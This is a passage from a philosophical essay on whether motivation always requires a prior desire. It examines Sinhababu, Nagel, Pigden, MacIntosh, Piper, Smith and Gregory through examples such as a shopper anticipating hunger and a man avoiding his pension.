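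This gives the Humean more evidence than the trip to the shop does. Sinhababu compares someone who moves away from a swarm of bees with an investor who hopes to buy some land and learns that it is not for sale. Both are looking after their own interests, but the person near the bees feels anxious and the investor feels disappointed. Prudence does not explain this difference, but an aversion in the first case and a positive desire in the second does. An opponent can accept this and reply that judgements sometimes produce aversions and sometimes positive desires. The feelings are evidence that a desire is present, which most opponents grant, but they do not show where it came from.

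### Howard and the neglected pension

Sinhababu explains Howard's refusal by distinguishing how strong a desire is in general from how much force it has at a particular moment. A man who is trying to give up smoking may want to quit more than he wants to smoke, even while he is asleep. In a smoky bar, his desire for a cigarette becomes so forceful that he lights one. His stronger general desire to quit explains why he usually stays away from such bars. Howard, too, may want a long life more than he wants to avoid injections. But the needle is closer and easier to picture than being a happy man of sixty, so his aversion to the needle has more force at that moment and he refuses.

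The same explanation works for a thirty-year-old man who accepts that being poor in old age would be much worse for him than missing a holiday, but books the holiday and pays nothing into his pension. Suppose his desire for a comfortable old age has a strength of 10 and his desire for the holiday has a strength of 6. If photographs of the beach double the force of his desire for the holiday to 12, he will book it. Sinhababu thinks many economists overlook this effect. Some argue that when governments borrow money to give to the public, people will save it all to pay the higher taxes that will follow. Sinhababu expects people to spend much of it, because they can picture what they would buy now more vividly than what they would gain by saving.

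We could explain whatever someone did by adjusting the vividness after the fact, but we can check the explanation in other ways. If the man with no pension would sign up for automatic deductions from next year's pay with no brochure in front of him, he probably does care about his old age. Visiting an elderly relative in a cold flat should then make him more willing to save. But if he is like Ridge's investor, who feels no closer to her future self than to a stranger, the visit might only make him feel sorry for his relative.

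Sinhababu says that it is rational to do what best satisfies one's general desires, so Howard is irrational. Korsgaard anticipated something like this and replied that telling people to follow what they "really want" already adds a requirement of reason. Hume was not entirely consistent here. Sugden (2020) argues in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences* that Hume's theory of mind leaves no room for calling choices rational or irrational, but that his theory of justice treats far-sighted preferences as the true ones and short-sighted choices as errors. Sinhababu defends his standard by saying that it fits what people ordinarily think, since being in a smoky bar does not give a man a better reason to smoke. Korsgaard may still be right that this standard needs more justification, but Howard's behaviour can be explained without it, by his desire to live, his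 aversion to needles and a difference in how vividly he pictures each.

Other critics think this leaves out Howard himself. In *Reflective Efficacy*, Bagnoli (2018) objects that Sinhababu cannot account for rational deliberation or for agents' authority over their own actions. A person deciding about an injection seems to do more than wait to see which desire is strongest. Sinhababu replies that her desires are part of her, so when they cause an action, she causes it. That explains why the action is hers, but people sometimes act on desires they wish they didn't have. Sinhababu has to treat that wish as one more desire, which may or may not be strong enough to prevent the action.

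### A new concern for health

The hardest cases for Sinhababu are those where someone seems to have reasoned her way to a new desire. Ruth is forty and has never thought much about her health. After a routine blood test, she looks up her results, works out that she is fairly likely to have a stroke before sixty, and judges that this would be terrible for her. The next morning she walks to work instead of driving, and within a month she cares a good deal about staying healthy. Did her judgement produce this concern, or did she already have a desire that staying healthy would serve?

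Sinhababu discusses a similar case from Darwall, about Roberta, a student with a sheltered upbringing. She sees a film about textile workers with low wages and lung disease, is shocked, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks her new awareness of their suffering is enough to explain her decision. Sinhababu answers that her shock is evidence of an older desire that people not suffer, because people feel displeasure when they learn that something they are averse to is worse than they thought. A man who despised the workers could understand the film just as well and go to work for their employers.

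Darwall objects that someone with such a desire would have thought about suffering before. Sinhababu replies that desires can lie dormant. He strongly wants his mother not to come to harm, but he rarely thinks about it because she lives somewhere safe. A bad dream about her would be enough to make him think about it.

If Ruth felt dread, that would similarly suggest that she already wanted to avoid pain, disability or an early death. It would not be conclusive, because if her judgement created a new aversion to having a stroke, that aversion would also cause dread, perhaps within a second or two. The dread would show only that she had an aversion by the time she felt it.

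Sinhababu also argues that his theory is simpler. Everyone accepts that hunger, thirst and lust are desires that move people, so a theory that explains Ruth's motivation in the same way needs fewer kinds of motivation than one that also allows judgements to create desires. This is a good reason to prefer his theory if both fit the facts equally well. But his theory may need many more individual desires, including some that nobody noticed, so it is simpler in only one respect. And if there is evidence that Ruth had no relevant desire before her test, the theory's simplicity is not a good reason to conclude that she had one.

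### Whether Humeans can always find an older desire

Ruth's life before the test is the obvious place to look for such evidence. If she always wore a seat belt, worried about odd pains and turned pale when her father had a stroke, a Humean can reasonably say that she had a dormant aversion to serious illness. This claim is much less plausible if she took none of the easy precautions she knew about, was never anxious about illness and watched her father's recovery without thinking of herself. Unlike Roberta's upbringing, Ruth's would not explain the lack of such signs, since she had plenty of occasions to worry.

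We can also ask what Ruth's new concern for her health depends on. Suppose the Humean says that she wants to be healthy only because she dreads being paralysed. If so, and a new drug removed that danger, her interest in her health should fade once she thought it through. If it remained, either it did not come from that dread or it had become independent of it, as interests sometimes do.

Identifying the older desire in advance would be more convincing. Psychologists could assess how a group of people feel about illness, what they notice and what precautions they take, and then give all of them the same information about their risks. If Sinhababu is right, those who showed earlier signs of caring should be the ones who develop a new concern. If people with no such signs changed as often, just by following the argument, that would count against him. The test would not settle everything, because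 Sinhababu allows that an opponent could explain differences between people by some other mental state, such as what each was already disposed to count as a reason.

A Humean can always fall back on a more general desire. If Ruth had no aversion to strokes, perhaps she wanted to avoid serious harm. If she showed no sign of that, perhaps she wanted her life to go well, or wanted to do whatever she had most reason to do. No description of her is detailed enough to rule out all of these desires.

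Sinhababu does not want to defend his theory in this way. He says we would have reason to reject it if people lacked the feelings it leads us to expect. This is a real test for desires such as hunger or the fear of spiders. But he holds that abstract aims are hard to picture and so produce calm desires, with little feeling, and a desire for one's own good is about as abstract as a desire can be. This is the desire a Humean is most likely to need in Ruth's case, but Sinhababu's theory predicts very little evidence of it apart from what she does. Ruth may well have it, since people who want many particular good things for themselves plausibly want their own good in general. But if the only sign of it is that she acted on her judgement, the Humean's opponent can explain the same action by the judgement.

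## Nagel's argument that concern for the future needs no prior desire

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel agreed with the Humeans that the shopper wants not to be hungry tomorrow. We can say this without asking about her feelings or her past, because it follows from her going to the shop to avoid hunger. But Nagel thought a desire we ascribe to her on this basis need not have helped to move her.

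Nagel discussed prudence in the second part of the book and altruism in the third. He wanted to show that a person's own future good can move her without an earlier desire to promote it, and then that other people's good can too.

### Motivated and unmotivated desires

Nagel called desires such as thirst "unmotivated", meaning that they come over people without their thinking. A motivated desire is one that a person reaches through reasoning or decision. Someone who gets thirsty on a walk has an unmotivated desire to drink. If she remembers a café in the next village and decides to go there, her desire to reach the village is motivated.

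The boundary is rough, because the same desire can be the result of one piece of reasoning and the starting point of another. As Pigden points out, someone may decide to go to the cinema because he wants a good time tonight, and he may want a good time only because he hopes it will lift his gloom. Humeans think if we trace the reasoning back far enough, we always find a desire that the person did not reason his way to. Nagel thought we might find only a thought, such as "I will be hungry tomorrow".

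### The argument

The argument itself takes up about a page (pp. 29–30). Applied to the shopper, it goes roughly like this:

1. The shopper goes to the shop because she thinks that otherwise she will be hungry tomorrow.
2. Whenever someone intentionally pursues a goal, we can truly ascribe to her a desire for that goal, whatever moved her to pursue it.
3. So the shopper wants not to be hungry tomorrow.
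4. If this desire is a motivated one, whatever explains it also explains why she is going to the shop.
5. That explanation may include an earlier desire, but nothing in steps 1 to 4 requires it to.
6. So the fact that she wants not to be hungry does not show that a desire helped to move her.

Nagel accepted step 2, the presence claim, but denied that the priority claim follows from it. It would be absurd to say that the shopper went out to avoid hunger but had no wish to avoid it. A Humean might take this absurdity as evidence that a desire must have caused her to go. Nagel's explanation is that the statement contradicts itself, because saying that she went out to avoid hunger already implies that she wished to avoid it. The desire is a logically necessary condition of her being moved by the thought of hunger, but that leaves open what caused her to go.

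Nagel stated his conclusion in two ways that are not equivalent. He first wrote that "nothing follows about the role of the desire" in making such thoughts effective. Two sentences later, he wrote that the desire is "not necessary either as a contributing influence or as a causal condition". The first statement means only that the Humean has not proved her case. The second means that the shopper could act without any desire helping to move her. To support it, Nagel needed to explain how a thought about tomorrow could move her by itself.

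### The present as one time among others

Nagel starts from the idea that genuine reasons are timeless. In *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the American philosopher Adrian Piper explains this with Nagel's example of a holiday in Italy. If the holiday will be a reason for the traveller to speak Italian when she is there, it is also a reason for her to learn Italian now, and so to enrol in a class. A dated reason, by contrast, counts only during a certain period, such as while she has a particular desire.

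Suppose it is Tuesday and the shopper will be hungry on Wednesday evening. On Wednesday evening she will think, "I have a reason to eat now." She can express the same reason in a way that does not depend on when she thinks it, as "There is a reason for me to eat on Wednesday evening." If that is true on Wednesday, it is already true on Tuesday, and it counts in favour of whatever she can do on Tuesday to make sure there is food in the house.

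A person might agree on Wednesday that she has a reason to eat that evening, but deny on Tuesday that this reason has anything to do with her. Nagel thought that she would then be treating her future self as less real than her present one. A prudent person sees the present as one of many equally real times in her life. She needs no special affection for Wednesday, only the recognition that it will be as real as Tuesday is.

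This explains why she has a reason to shop, but not why she acts on it. To explain that, Nagel relied on the claim, which Piper also describes, that judging that one has a reason to do something always has some power to motivate. This is a form of internalism, and Mele's grieving Eve, who feels no inclination to do what she believes she ought to, seems to be a counterexample. Someone could therefore accept everything Nagel said about time and still think that the shopper needs a desire.

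Nagel accepted that prudent people have a general desire for their own future welfare, but he thought that such desires "embody our acceptance of the principles of practical reason". In his view, a woman who recognises that next year is as real as this one will want next year to go well, and wanting this is part of accepting the principle. A Humean reverses the explanation, holding that the woman finds the principle attractive because she already wants her life to go well.

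*The Possibility of Altruism* does not offer a neutral way to choose between these explanations. *Thomas Nagel* (2008), a book about Nagel's philosophy, interprets his strategy as "transcendental", a term from Kant, meaning that he assumed reasoning can move people to act and asked what must be true if it can. If this is right, his account describes how reason could move the shopper, but it will not persuade a Humean who doubts that reason moves anyone.

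### How Foot, McDowell and Dancy used the argument

Foot quoted Nagel's argument with approval in the paper that introduced the shopper. She concluded that a want in this thin sense cannot give the shopper a reason to shop. Almost thirty years later, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), she wrote that Nagel had shown that prudence can motivate on its own. She now said the same of people who do what is right because they think it is right. Such people do want to do the right thing, but Foot saw this as just another way of saying why they do it.

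McDowell had helped to push Foot in this direction. In the 1970s, she held that moral requirements apply to people only if they have suitable ends. In a 1978 paper, McDowell pointed out that she had already accepted Nagel's argument about prudence. If a man's view of the facts can move him to look after his own interests, without a desire as an "independent extra component", then a kind person's view of a situation might move her to help in the same way. McDowell concluded that moral requirements do not depend on desires. He thought that nobody could fully share a virtuous person's view of a situation and see no reason to act as she does.

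Nagel, Foot and McDowell all allowed that some desires, such as thirst, help to produce actions, but the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy denied this. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he argued that every desire is like the shopper's desire to avoid hunger, so that even when we say "he wants a drink", we only report that something has moved a man to get one. According to Pigden, Dancy offered no direct argument for this "pure theory". Dancy quoted Nagel's passage and argued that, once we accept it, a theory that treats all desires alike is better than Nagel's mixed one.

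### Pigden's reply

Pigden thinks that these philosophers relied heavily on a bad argument. He notes that step 3 does not follow from step 1 by logic alone, because step 1 does not mention desire. It follows only if we add step 2, which Nagel treated as a truth about our concepts. Nagel then inferred that "she wants not to be hungry" adds nothing to what we know about the shopper from step 1, and that we therefore need not suppose that her desire did anything.

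Pigden replies with a parallel case. It is a conceptual truth that every son has, or has had, parents, so if John is a son, it follows that he has, or has had, parents. But it would be ridiculous to conclude that John's parents played no causal part in his existence, because being a parent means having played such a part.

So a description of someone can entail that something exists, and that thing can still have been a cause. If nobody counts as shopping to avoid hunger unless she wants to avoid it, then saying that the shopper did so implies that she has this desire. According to Pigden, this shows that acting on a belief involves more than Nagel thought, not that having a desire involves less. Whether the desire helped to cause the trip depends on what desires are, and we can't learn that from how easily we can infer that she has one.

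Nagel could repair the argument by changing step 2 to say that when someone pursues a goal, it follows that she has a desire that *plays no causal role*. The conclusion would then follow, but only because the new premise assumes it, and Pigden sees no reason to believe that premise.

Pigden argues that saying the shopper wants to avoid hunger differs from saying she is acting to avoid it, although her trip is evidence for both. Much else could be evidence of the desire. If she had stayed at home and asked a friend to bring some bread, she would not have gone shopping to avoid hunger, but we would still have concluded that she wanted to avoid it. Treating the two statements as equivalent may also make Nagel's argument look better than it is.

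### Whether Nagel meant to prove less

When Pigden presented an earlier version of his paper at Reading in 2006, philosophers there objected that he had misread Nagel. On their reading, Nagel may have wanted only to stop Humeans from making their view true by definition. He would then be arguing that our concepts of belief and desire do not rule out a person whose belief moves her without the help of a desire.

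Pigden replies that this would not be enough for Nagel's purposes. Nothing in the concept of a pig rules out flying, but pigs can't fly. Nagel wanted to show that a callous man who ignores someone's pain is making a mistake. Suppose that human beings cannot be moved to relieve suffering unless they already care about it, and that not caring is not irrational. Then the callous man can ignore the pain without making a mistake, even if we can imagine a creature with a different psychology.

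Pigden also thinks the argument fails to prove even this weaker conclusion, because Nagel grants step 2. Suppose "desire" means, in part, a state that causes people to do what they think will bring about its object. If step 2 is a conceptual truth, then so is the claim that nobody acts for an end without a desire that can cause such actions. Nagel can avoid this only by assuming that "desire" is not a causal concept, which is much of what he wanted to show.

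Oddly, Pigden believes the weaker conclusion himself. He takes a desire to be a readiness to use many different means. On this account, a shopper who walked to the supermarket to avoid hunger but would not open her tin of soup would be acting on a means-end belief without desiring to avoid hunger. He thinks our concepts allow for such a person, so he rejects step 2.

To find out whether people ordinarily think of desires as causes, Pigden gave a questionnaire to 65 first-year students at Oxford Brookes University and 74 at the University of Otago in New Zealand. In one question, Stalin orders Khrushchev to perform a strenuous peasant dance. Khrushchev would much rather not, but he believes that if he refuses, Stalin will have him arrested and perhaps shot. About 85% of the students at each university said yes when asked whether a desire not to be arrested and shot caused him to dance. Another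 question asked whether a desire for light caused Alice to flip a light switch, and 72% said yes at Oxford Brookes and 89% at Otago.

These results make it hard to claim that ordinary speakers think of desires as mere shadows of actions. But each question named a desire and asked whether it was a cause. Students who thought that Khrushchev's fear of being shot was a cause would therefore answer yes, whatever they thought had produced the fear. Pigden himself says that the survey is about how people think of desires rather than what desires are.

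### What is left of the argument

Pigden's reply is very effective against McDowell's and Dancy's use of the argument. They wanted to conclude that certain desires play no part in motivating action, and the example of sons and parents shows that this does not follow. The reply is much less effective against the claim that a judgement can produce a desire.

John's parents must have existed before he did, but from some conceptual truths we can infer only that a cause was present, not how long it had been there. If a man dies of poisoning, there must have been poison in his body and it must have helped to kill him, but he may have swallowed it only an hour earlier. In the same way, the carefree shopper's desire to avoid hunger may help to cause her trip even if she had no such desire until noon, when she judged that being hungry tomorrow would be bad for her. Pigden usually treats the desire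 for an end as the place where reasoning starts, but Nagel allows in this passage that the desire may itself be motivated. Nagel asked whether such a desire always depends on another desire.

Nagel's argument therefore refutes one argument for Humeanism. A Humean cannot show that the desire came first by pointing out that everyone who acts prudently wants what she is acting for. She needs a further reason, such as Sinhababu's claim that reasoning yields new desires only from old ones. But while Nagel's argument leaves open the possibility that a judgement produced the shopper's desire, it provides no evidence that this has ever happened.

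Paul Hurley (2007), in *Desire, Judgment, and Reason*, develops an option that Nagel mentioned at the start of his book but did not take. On this view, all motivation involves desire, but reason helps determine which desires people have. Nagel thought that desires were given before any reasoning began, which would rule out this option. Hurley points out that many later philosophers, including Warren Quinn, Joseph Raz and Scanlon, have rejected that assumption. If they are right, someone who thinks that the carefree shopper's judgement moved her can also say that the shopper had a real desire, and had it for a reason.

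### The persimmon

Nagel also attacked the form of the Humean view of normative reasons on which only a person's present desires give them reasons. In a version of his best-known example, Anna wants on Monday to eat a persimmon on Tuesday, but she knows that by then the desire will have gone and she will get nothing out of eating one. On this view, she has a reason on Monday to buy a persimmon. Nagel thought it would clearly be irrational for her to act on this desire.

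The obvious reply is that desires about the future do not give people reasons in the present. But Maslen (2002) notes in *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* that Humeans need such desires to explain prudence. On their account, the shopper has a reason to go out because she now wants not to be hungry tomorrow. If they exclude Anna's desire because its object is in the future, they have to exclude the shopper's too. Maslen argues that Humeanism, correctly understood, can account both for prudence and for other actions that people take because of present desires about the future.

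A Humean can reply that most people who want a persimmon tomorrow want to eat one if they still feel like it. If Anna's desire is like that, buying a persimmon she knows she won't feel like eating would do nothing to satisfy it. To avoid this reply, Nagel needs her to want the persimmon whether or not she will enjoy it. That desire is very odd, and its oddness may be why acting on it seems irrational.

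People also have sensible desires that they do not expect to last. A smoker who wants not to smoke tomorrow may know that by tomorrow evening she will want a cigarette more than anything. If she throws her cigarettes away today, she acts on a present desire against a future one, which seems prudent. So the trouble with the persimmon cannot just be that Anna will have stopped wanting it. Nagel could say that the smoker has a timeless reason to protect her lungs, whereas Anna has no such reason to eat a persimmon. A Humean could say that good health serves many of the smoker's lasting desires, while eating the persimmon serves nothing else Anna wants.

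The example is about what Anna has reason to do, and everyone can agree that an odd desire might move her. It bears on the theory of motivation only because it seems to show that prudence is more than a present desire about the future. But a Humean can explain why Anna's desire is sillier than the shopper's without supposing that the shopper's motivation has a different source.

### A decision-theoretic reply

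Nagel had several such objections to the view that only present desires give people reasons. That view implies that a person may have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want later, and that she may have reason to do something now that she expects to have reason to undo. MacIntosh (2001) gives the most detailed answer in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, using decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. In decision theory, a person with orderly preferences ranks the possible outcomes and gives each a number, its utility. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if she does the action. She should do the action with the highest expected utility.

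MacIntosh thinks that future desires enter this calculation in three ways. One is through what he calls a prudent preference, a person's present desire that her future desires be satisfied. Another is that she may need to satisfy a future desire to get something she wants now. In his example, a man who is not hungry wants to write later and knows that he will need to eat by then. He has a reason to get food in, even if he does not care about his future hunger for its own sake.

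The third possibility is that a future desire will get in the way. In one of MacIntosh's examples, a woman most wants a demanding career but expects to develop a strong desire to have children. Suppose she gives the demanding career a utility of 10, a less demanding one 7, and a series of temporary jobs 0. If she would have an 80% chance of succeeding in either career, she should train for the demanding one, since its expected utility is 8 and the other's is 5.6. But if the desire for children would reduce her chance in the demanding career to 40%, its expected utility falls to 4 and she should train for the other. MacIntosh compares the future desire to a force of nature. The woman has to plan around it, but the desire itself gives her no reason to act.

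This also explains what is wrong with buying the persimmon. If Anna is almost certain to leave it in the bowl on Tuesday, buying it will hardly change the chance that she eats it, so even a strong desire gives her very little reason to buy it. The explanation is limited, though, because if she could easily arrange today for someone to make her eat it tomorrow, the calculation might favour doing so, and that seems no more sensible than buying it.

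MacIntosh's general answer is that only the desires a person has at a given time give her reasons to act at that time. He accepts that a person has no reason to prepare for tomorrow if she has no prudent preference and her present aims do not depend on her future comfort. Nagel found this absurd, and the calculations do not make it less so. They show that a Humean can give consistent advice to someone whose desires will change, but a woman who treats her future hunger as an external event is exactly the sort of person Nagel accused of not taking her future seriously.

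MacIntosh also argues that reasons cannot always be timeless, using a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. The leader of a nuclear power wants to minimise harm. The enemy will probably attack unless she sincerely wants to retaliate, although retaliation would only kill more people. She should not form this desire if people should desire only good outcomes, but she should if people should do whatever will bring about good outcomes. MacIntosh concludes that, on Nagel's theory, she both should and should not form the desire. He acknowledges that most philosophers would say it is rational for her to give herself an irrational desire. That description seems natural, and it leaves Nagel's view of prudence largely intact.

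### Whether a future reason counts because the future is one's own

Some later Humeans have moved closer to Nagel. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young mountaineer who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may be disabled and in pain for the rest of his life, but he does not care now. Most Humeans about reasons have said he has no reason to be careful unless he now wants something that a fall would spoil. David Sobel disagrees. He still bases reasons on desires, but he thinks the mountaineer's future desire to be free of pain will give him a reason then, and that a principle of rationality transfers this reason to the present.

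Sobel also considers limiting the principle to desires for something at the time the person has the desire. That would deal with the persimmon, since Anna never wants to eat one while eating it. But Shemmer objects that the limit excludes far too many desires, such as one this afternoon to go dancing tonight.

Sobel supports his principle by pointing out that the mountaineer and the injured man would be the same person. Shemmer replies that this is not enough, since a person's birthday in ten years' time will be his own but gives him no reason to celebrate it today. This is also a difficulty for Nagel, who based prudence on the idea of a single person who exists at many times. The mountaineer can agree that the man in the wheelchair would be him, and would be just as real as he is now, and still ask why that man's reasons should count today. Nagel would say that the mountaineer has not fully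 taken in what he claims to accept. But we would need some sign of this other than his recklessness, as we would with the carefree shopper's twin, who supposedly only repeats the words. Experiments on how people imagine their own future may provide such a sign.

### Piper's objection

Piper is not a Humean, and she calls *The Possibility of Altruism* the "unsurpassed modern classic" of Kantian moral psychology. Nagel said that prudent people act on principles that express their view of themselves as people who exist over time. But Piper thinks he left out the part of the theory he most needed, an explanation of how viewing oneself this way could cause someone to act.

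Nagel described his alternative to the Humean theory as "motivational action at a distance, over time or between persons". Piper notes that this sounds as if tomorrow's hunger causes the shopper to go out today. A future event can't do that, and she may go out today even if a neighbour later invites her to dinner and the hunger never comes. Her thinking today about tomorrow's hunger could send her out. But Nagel also rejected the idea that every motivation must be an "inner force", and Piper reads him as denying that any mental event of this kind is needed. If Piper is right, Nagel removed the desire from the explanation without replacing it with anything that could cause the shopper to act.

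A Humean can reply that reason does not require anyone to think of herself as a person who exists over time, and that the idea moves only those who have an unmotivated desire to think of themselves that way. Nagel's remark that general desires "embody" our acceptance of rational principles makes this reply easier to defend. Piper thinks Nagel conceded too much even if he meant only that people express their acceptance by having certain desires. If he meant that the desires lead people to accept the principles, he gave up the argument altogether.

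Nagel could answer that the Humean has the same problem, since she must also explain how a desire causes an action. But the Humean can appeal to the dispositional theory, on which a desire just is a disposition to act. If Nagel says that a rational person is similarly disposed to act on her beliefs about her future good, the Humean will ask how that disposition differs from a desire for her future good. The shopper might well have had the disposition before she looked in her cupboard, and if it is a desire, the priority claim would be true of her after all.

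Piper suggests a better answer. She thinks Nagel should have said that "motivated desire" can describe an episode of reasoning that itself moves a person to act. When the carefree shopper works out at noon that she will be hungry tomorrow and that this will be bad for her, her reasoning is an event in her mind at that time, so it can cause her to fetch her coat. On this proposal, nothing on Wednesday has to cause what she does earlier, and her reasoning does not need to produce a separate desire before she can act. A Humean who thinks that desires are dispositions to act may call this reasoning a desire, but the shopper would not have had that desire before noon.

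## Whether a judgement can itself be a desire

If a desire is just a disposition to act, the carefree shopper's thinking at noon might itself be a desire, since it disposes her to go out. Most Humeans would reject this because they think that beliefs and desires are different kinds of state, and that a judgement about what is good for someone is a belief. Michael Smith gives the best-known argument for their view. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls him its most prominent contemporary defender.

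### Smith's argument

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues roughly like this:

1. Anyone who is moved to act for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.
4. So anyone who is moved to act for a reason has a desire.

Step 1 is easy to accept. If the shopper goes out because otherwise she will be hungry tomorrow, her goal is to avoid being hungry. The other steps rely on the idea that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this difference, though not under that name, in *Intention* (1957). A man takes a shopping list round a town while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list.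 If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. A desire is like the shopping list, and a belief is like the detective's record.

As Lauria and Deonna (2017) point out in *The Nature of Desire*, this is a metaphor. Smith replaced it with a claim about what beliefs and desires tend to do. When the shopper sees that there is no bread in the cupboard, a belief that there is some will tend to disappear, but a desire for there to be some will tend to remain and will dispose her to get some. On this account, to have a goal is to be disposed to bring something about. That is very nearly the dispositional theory's definition of a desire, so step 3 needs little further support.

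People don't always behave as the account predicts. A mother may still believe her son is honest after watching him steal, and a man may stop wanting a job once he hears that someone else has it. Smith can say that these are exceptions to a rough tendency. Alex Gregory argues in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) that we should instead understand direction of fit in normative terms. On this view, the mother ought to give up her belief because it doesn't match the world, but the man's failure to get the job doesn't mean he ought to stop wanting it.

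The normative account classifies both states correctly, but it makes Smith's argument harder to complete. A fact about how people ought to respond to a mismatch does not explain why the shopper goes out. A Humean who adopts this account has to show separately that nobody can be moved by a state that ought to match the world.

### How much the argument proves

Smith's argument supports the presence claim. It applies equally to the carefree shopper and the careful one, because both have a goal while walking to the shop. But the four steps don't establish how long either of them has had the goal or how she came to have it, so the argument leaves the priority claim open.

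Smith did not mean to rule out desires that come from judgements. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) quotes his remark that Humeans can accept that certain beliefs and desires are "rationally required" to occur together. He also thinks that a belief about what one would want if fully rational can produce a new desire. Suppose a man realises that he would want to see a dentist if he were thinking clearly. If he is rational, he will come to want to see one, and this desire will move him to go. This kind of reasoning is compatible with all four steps, though Sinhababu rejects it.

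Smith has kept to this combination. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he accepted the Humean philosophy of mind while discussing theories that tie judgements of value closely to desire. Looking back much later on *The Moral Problem* (1994), he was still convinced that Hume was right about motivation and still accepted moral rationalism, roughly the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason.

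Philip Pettit complained in a reply, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith had neither brought out the central issue nor settled it in the Humeans' favour. The complaint seems fair, because an opponent can accept Smith's conclusion by saying either that the shopper's judgement caused the shopper's desire or that the judgement was the desire. Smith's argument rules out the second answer only if a state that ought to fit the world, or tends to, cannot also be a state that the world must fit.

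### Beliefs that are also desires

The philosopher J. E. J. Altham used the word "besire" for a single state that is both a belief and a desire. If the shopper's judgement is a besire, it represents hunger tomorrow as bad for her and disposes her to avoid it. The presence claim would then be true of her, but the separate-component claim false.

Smith called a state with both directions of fit "plain incoherent". Suppose a shopper had a single state that was both a belief that there is bread in the cupboard and a desire that there be bread there. When the shopper saw that there was none, the state would tend to disappear because it was a belief and tend to remain because it was a desire, and it could not do both.

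But a besire can coherently combine a belief and a desire about different things. The shopper believes *that hunger tomorrow would be bad for her* and desires *that she not be hungry tomorrow*. If she ends up hungry anyway, that is no evidence that hunger isn't bad, so she can keep believing that it is and keep wanting to eat. If a doctor convinces her that a day's hunger would do her good, her besire should disappear altogether.

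Simple animals may have states of roughly this kind. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan gives the example of a bee that watches another bee's dance and flies to the nectar. She thinks it would be superfluous to suppose that the bee forms a belief about where the nectar is, combines it with a desire for nectar, and decides to go. The bee has one inner representation, which shows where the nectar is and also guides its flight. (Active inference, a theory that comes from neuroscience, similarly uses predictions to guide action.)

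A person's belief about where to find food is much more flexible. The shopper can use what she knows about the supermarket to get bread, to give a stranger directions, or to avoid a former boyfriend who works there. Her belief stays the same while her goal changes, which is a good reason to distinguish the two. But this is a means-end belief, and the proposal about besires concerns her judgement that hunger would be bad for her. It is much harder to hold that judgement while aiming to be hungry, although someone who wants to punish herself might do so.

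A more serious objection is that even here an agent can keep the belief and lose the motivation. Mele's grieving Eve still thinks that a meal would do her good but has no inclination to make one. If a besire is a belief and a desire in one state, it is hard to see how she could lose only the desire. On the Humean view, she had a belief and a separate desire, and grief removed only the desire.

The defender of besires has two replies. The first, suggested by McDowell's approach, is that Eve no longer sees the meal quite as she did. She would have lost the whole besire and been left with an ordinary belief that she expresses in the same words. This is possible, but to support it we would need some difference in what she believes, or in how she reasons about food, besides her lack of motivation.

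The other reply is that a thing can lose one function and keep another. A sofa bed with a broken mechanism may still be a good sofa, and it doesn't follow that it was two pieces of furniture all along. Similarly, Eve's judgement may be a state that used to move her and no longer does.

This reply is stronger, but it concedes a lot to the Humean. The sofa bed stopped working because a part broke. Likewise, if grief has changed something in Eve while leaving her beliefs alone, then part of what used to move her could vary independently of her beliefs, as the separate-component claim says. The remaining question is whether that part is a desire. If it was a general supply of energy that every judgement and desire draws on, it was not a desire to eat.

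### Gregory's theory

Some philosophers think all desires are beliefs of a particular kind. According to McCormack (2023), Gregory holds that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. On this view, the shopper wants to go to the shop if and only if she believes that something favours going. If she reaches that belief by reasoning, she also acquires the desire by reasoning, without needing an earlier desire.

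Gregory can accept that nobody acts without a desire, so he can agree with most of what Humeans say about how desires lead people to the means. But he disagrees with Hume's claim that a passion cannot be false. If a desire is a belief about reasons, it is false when there is no such reason. So when the shopper's flatmate has filled the fridge, her desire to go is itself a mistake, as well as resting on one.

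The view also requires one state to have two directions of fit, in the same harmless way as a besire. The shopper's belief is supposed to match the facts about what she has reason to do, and it disposes her to make it true that she goes to the shop.

Appetites are an obvious difficulty for Gregory's theory. A patient fasting before an operation may be ravenous, although she is certain that she shouldn't eat. But the theory requires only that she believe she has *a* reason to eat. She may well think that eating would be pleasant and would stop her stomach hurting, but that the danger under anaesthetic matters far more. Another possible reply is that hunger is an unpleasant sensation, not a desire, and that the patient's desire to eat is her belief that this sensation gives her a reason to eat.

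These replies work less well for someone who craves a cigarette but no longer enjoys smoking and sees nothing to be said for it. A defender can insist that part of the smoker still believes there is a reason to smoke. But the smoker would deny this, and we usually need evidence besides the craving to attribute a belief that someone sincerely denies. McCormack compares Gregory's theory with perceptualism, the view that a desire represents an action as good in a way analogous to perception. The cigarette may seem good to the smoker even though he knows it isn't, just as a straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Perceptualism describes the craving better, but it does not make the smoker's judgement a desire, because something's seeming good is different from judging it good.

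Dogs present a different difficulty, since they want their dinner but it is hard to believe that they have beliefs about normative reasons. A defender could reply that the belief need not be sophisticated. A dog can believe that there is food in its bowl without having a theory of food, and perhaps it can also take the bowl to be worth going to. But "taking the bowl to be worth going to" may then mean no more than being disposed to go to it, in which case Gregory's theory would differ from a Humean's only in wording. If dogs instead have desires that are not beliefs, people probably have some too, because dogs and people share much of their biology. Timothy Schroeder argues in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's book that empirical evidence counts against theories of this kind.

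The theory's implications for depression depend on what Eve believes. If she thinks that she has a reason to eat, on Gregory's view she wants to eat, and depression has stopped this desire from having its usual effect. Eve would probably say that she doesn't want to eat, but that isn't decisive, because Humeans think that a desire moves the shopper to go shopping even though she says she doesn't want to go.

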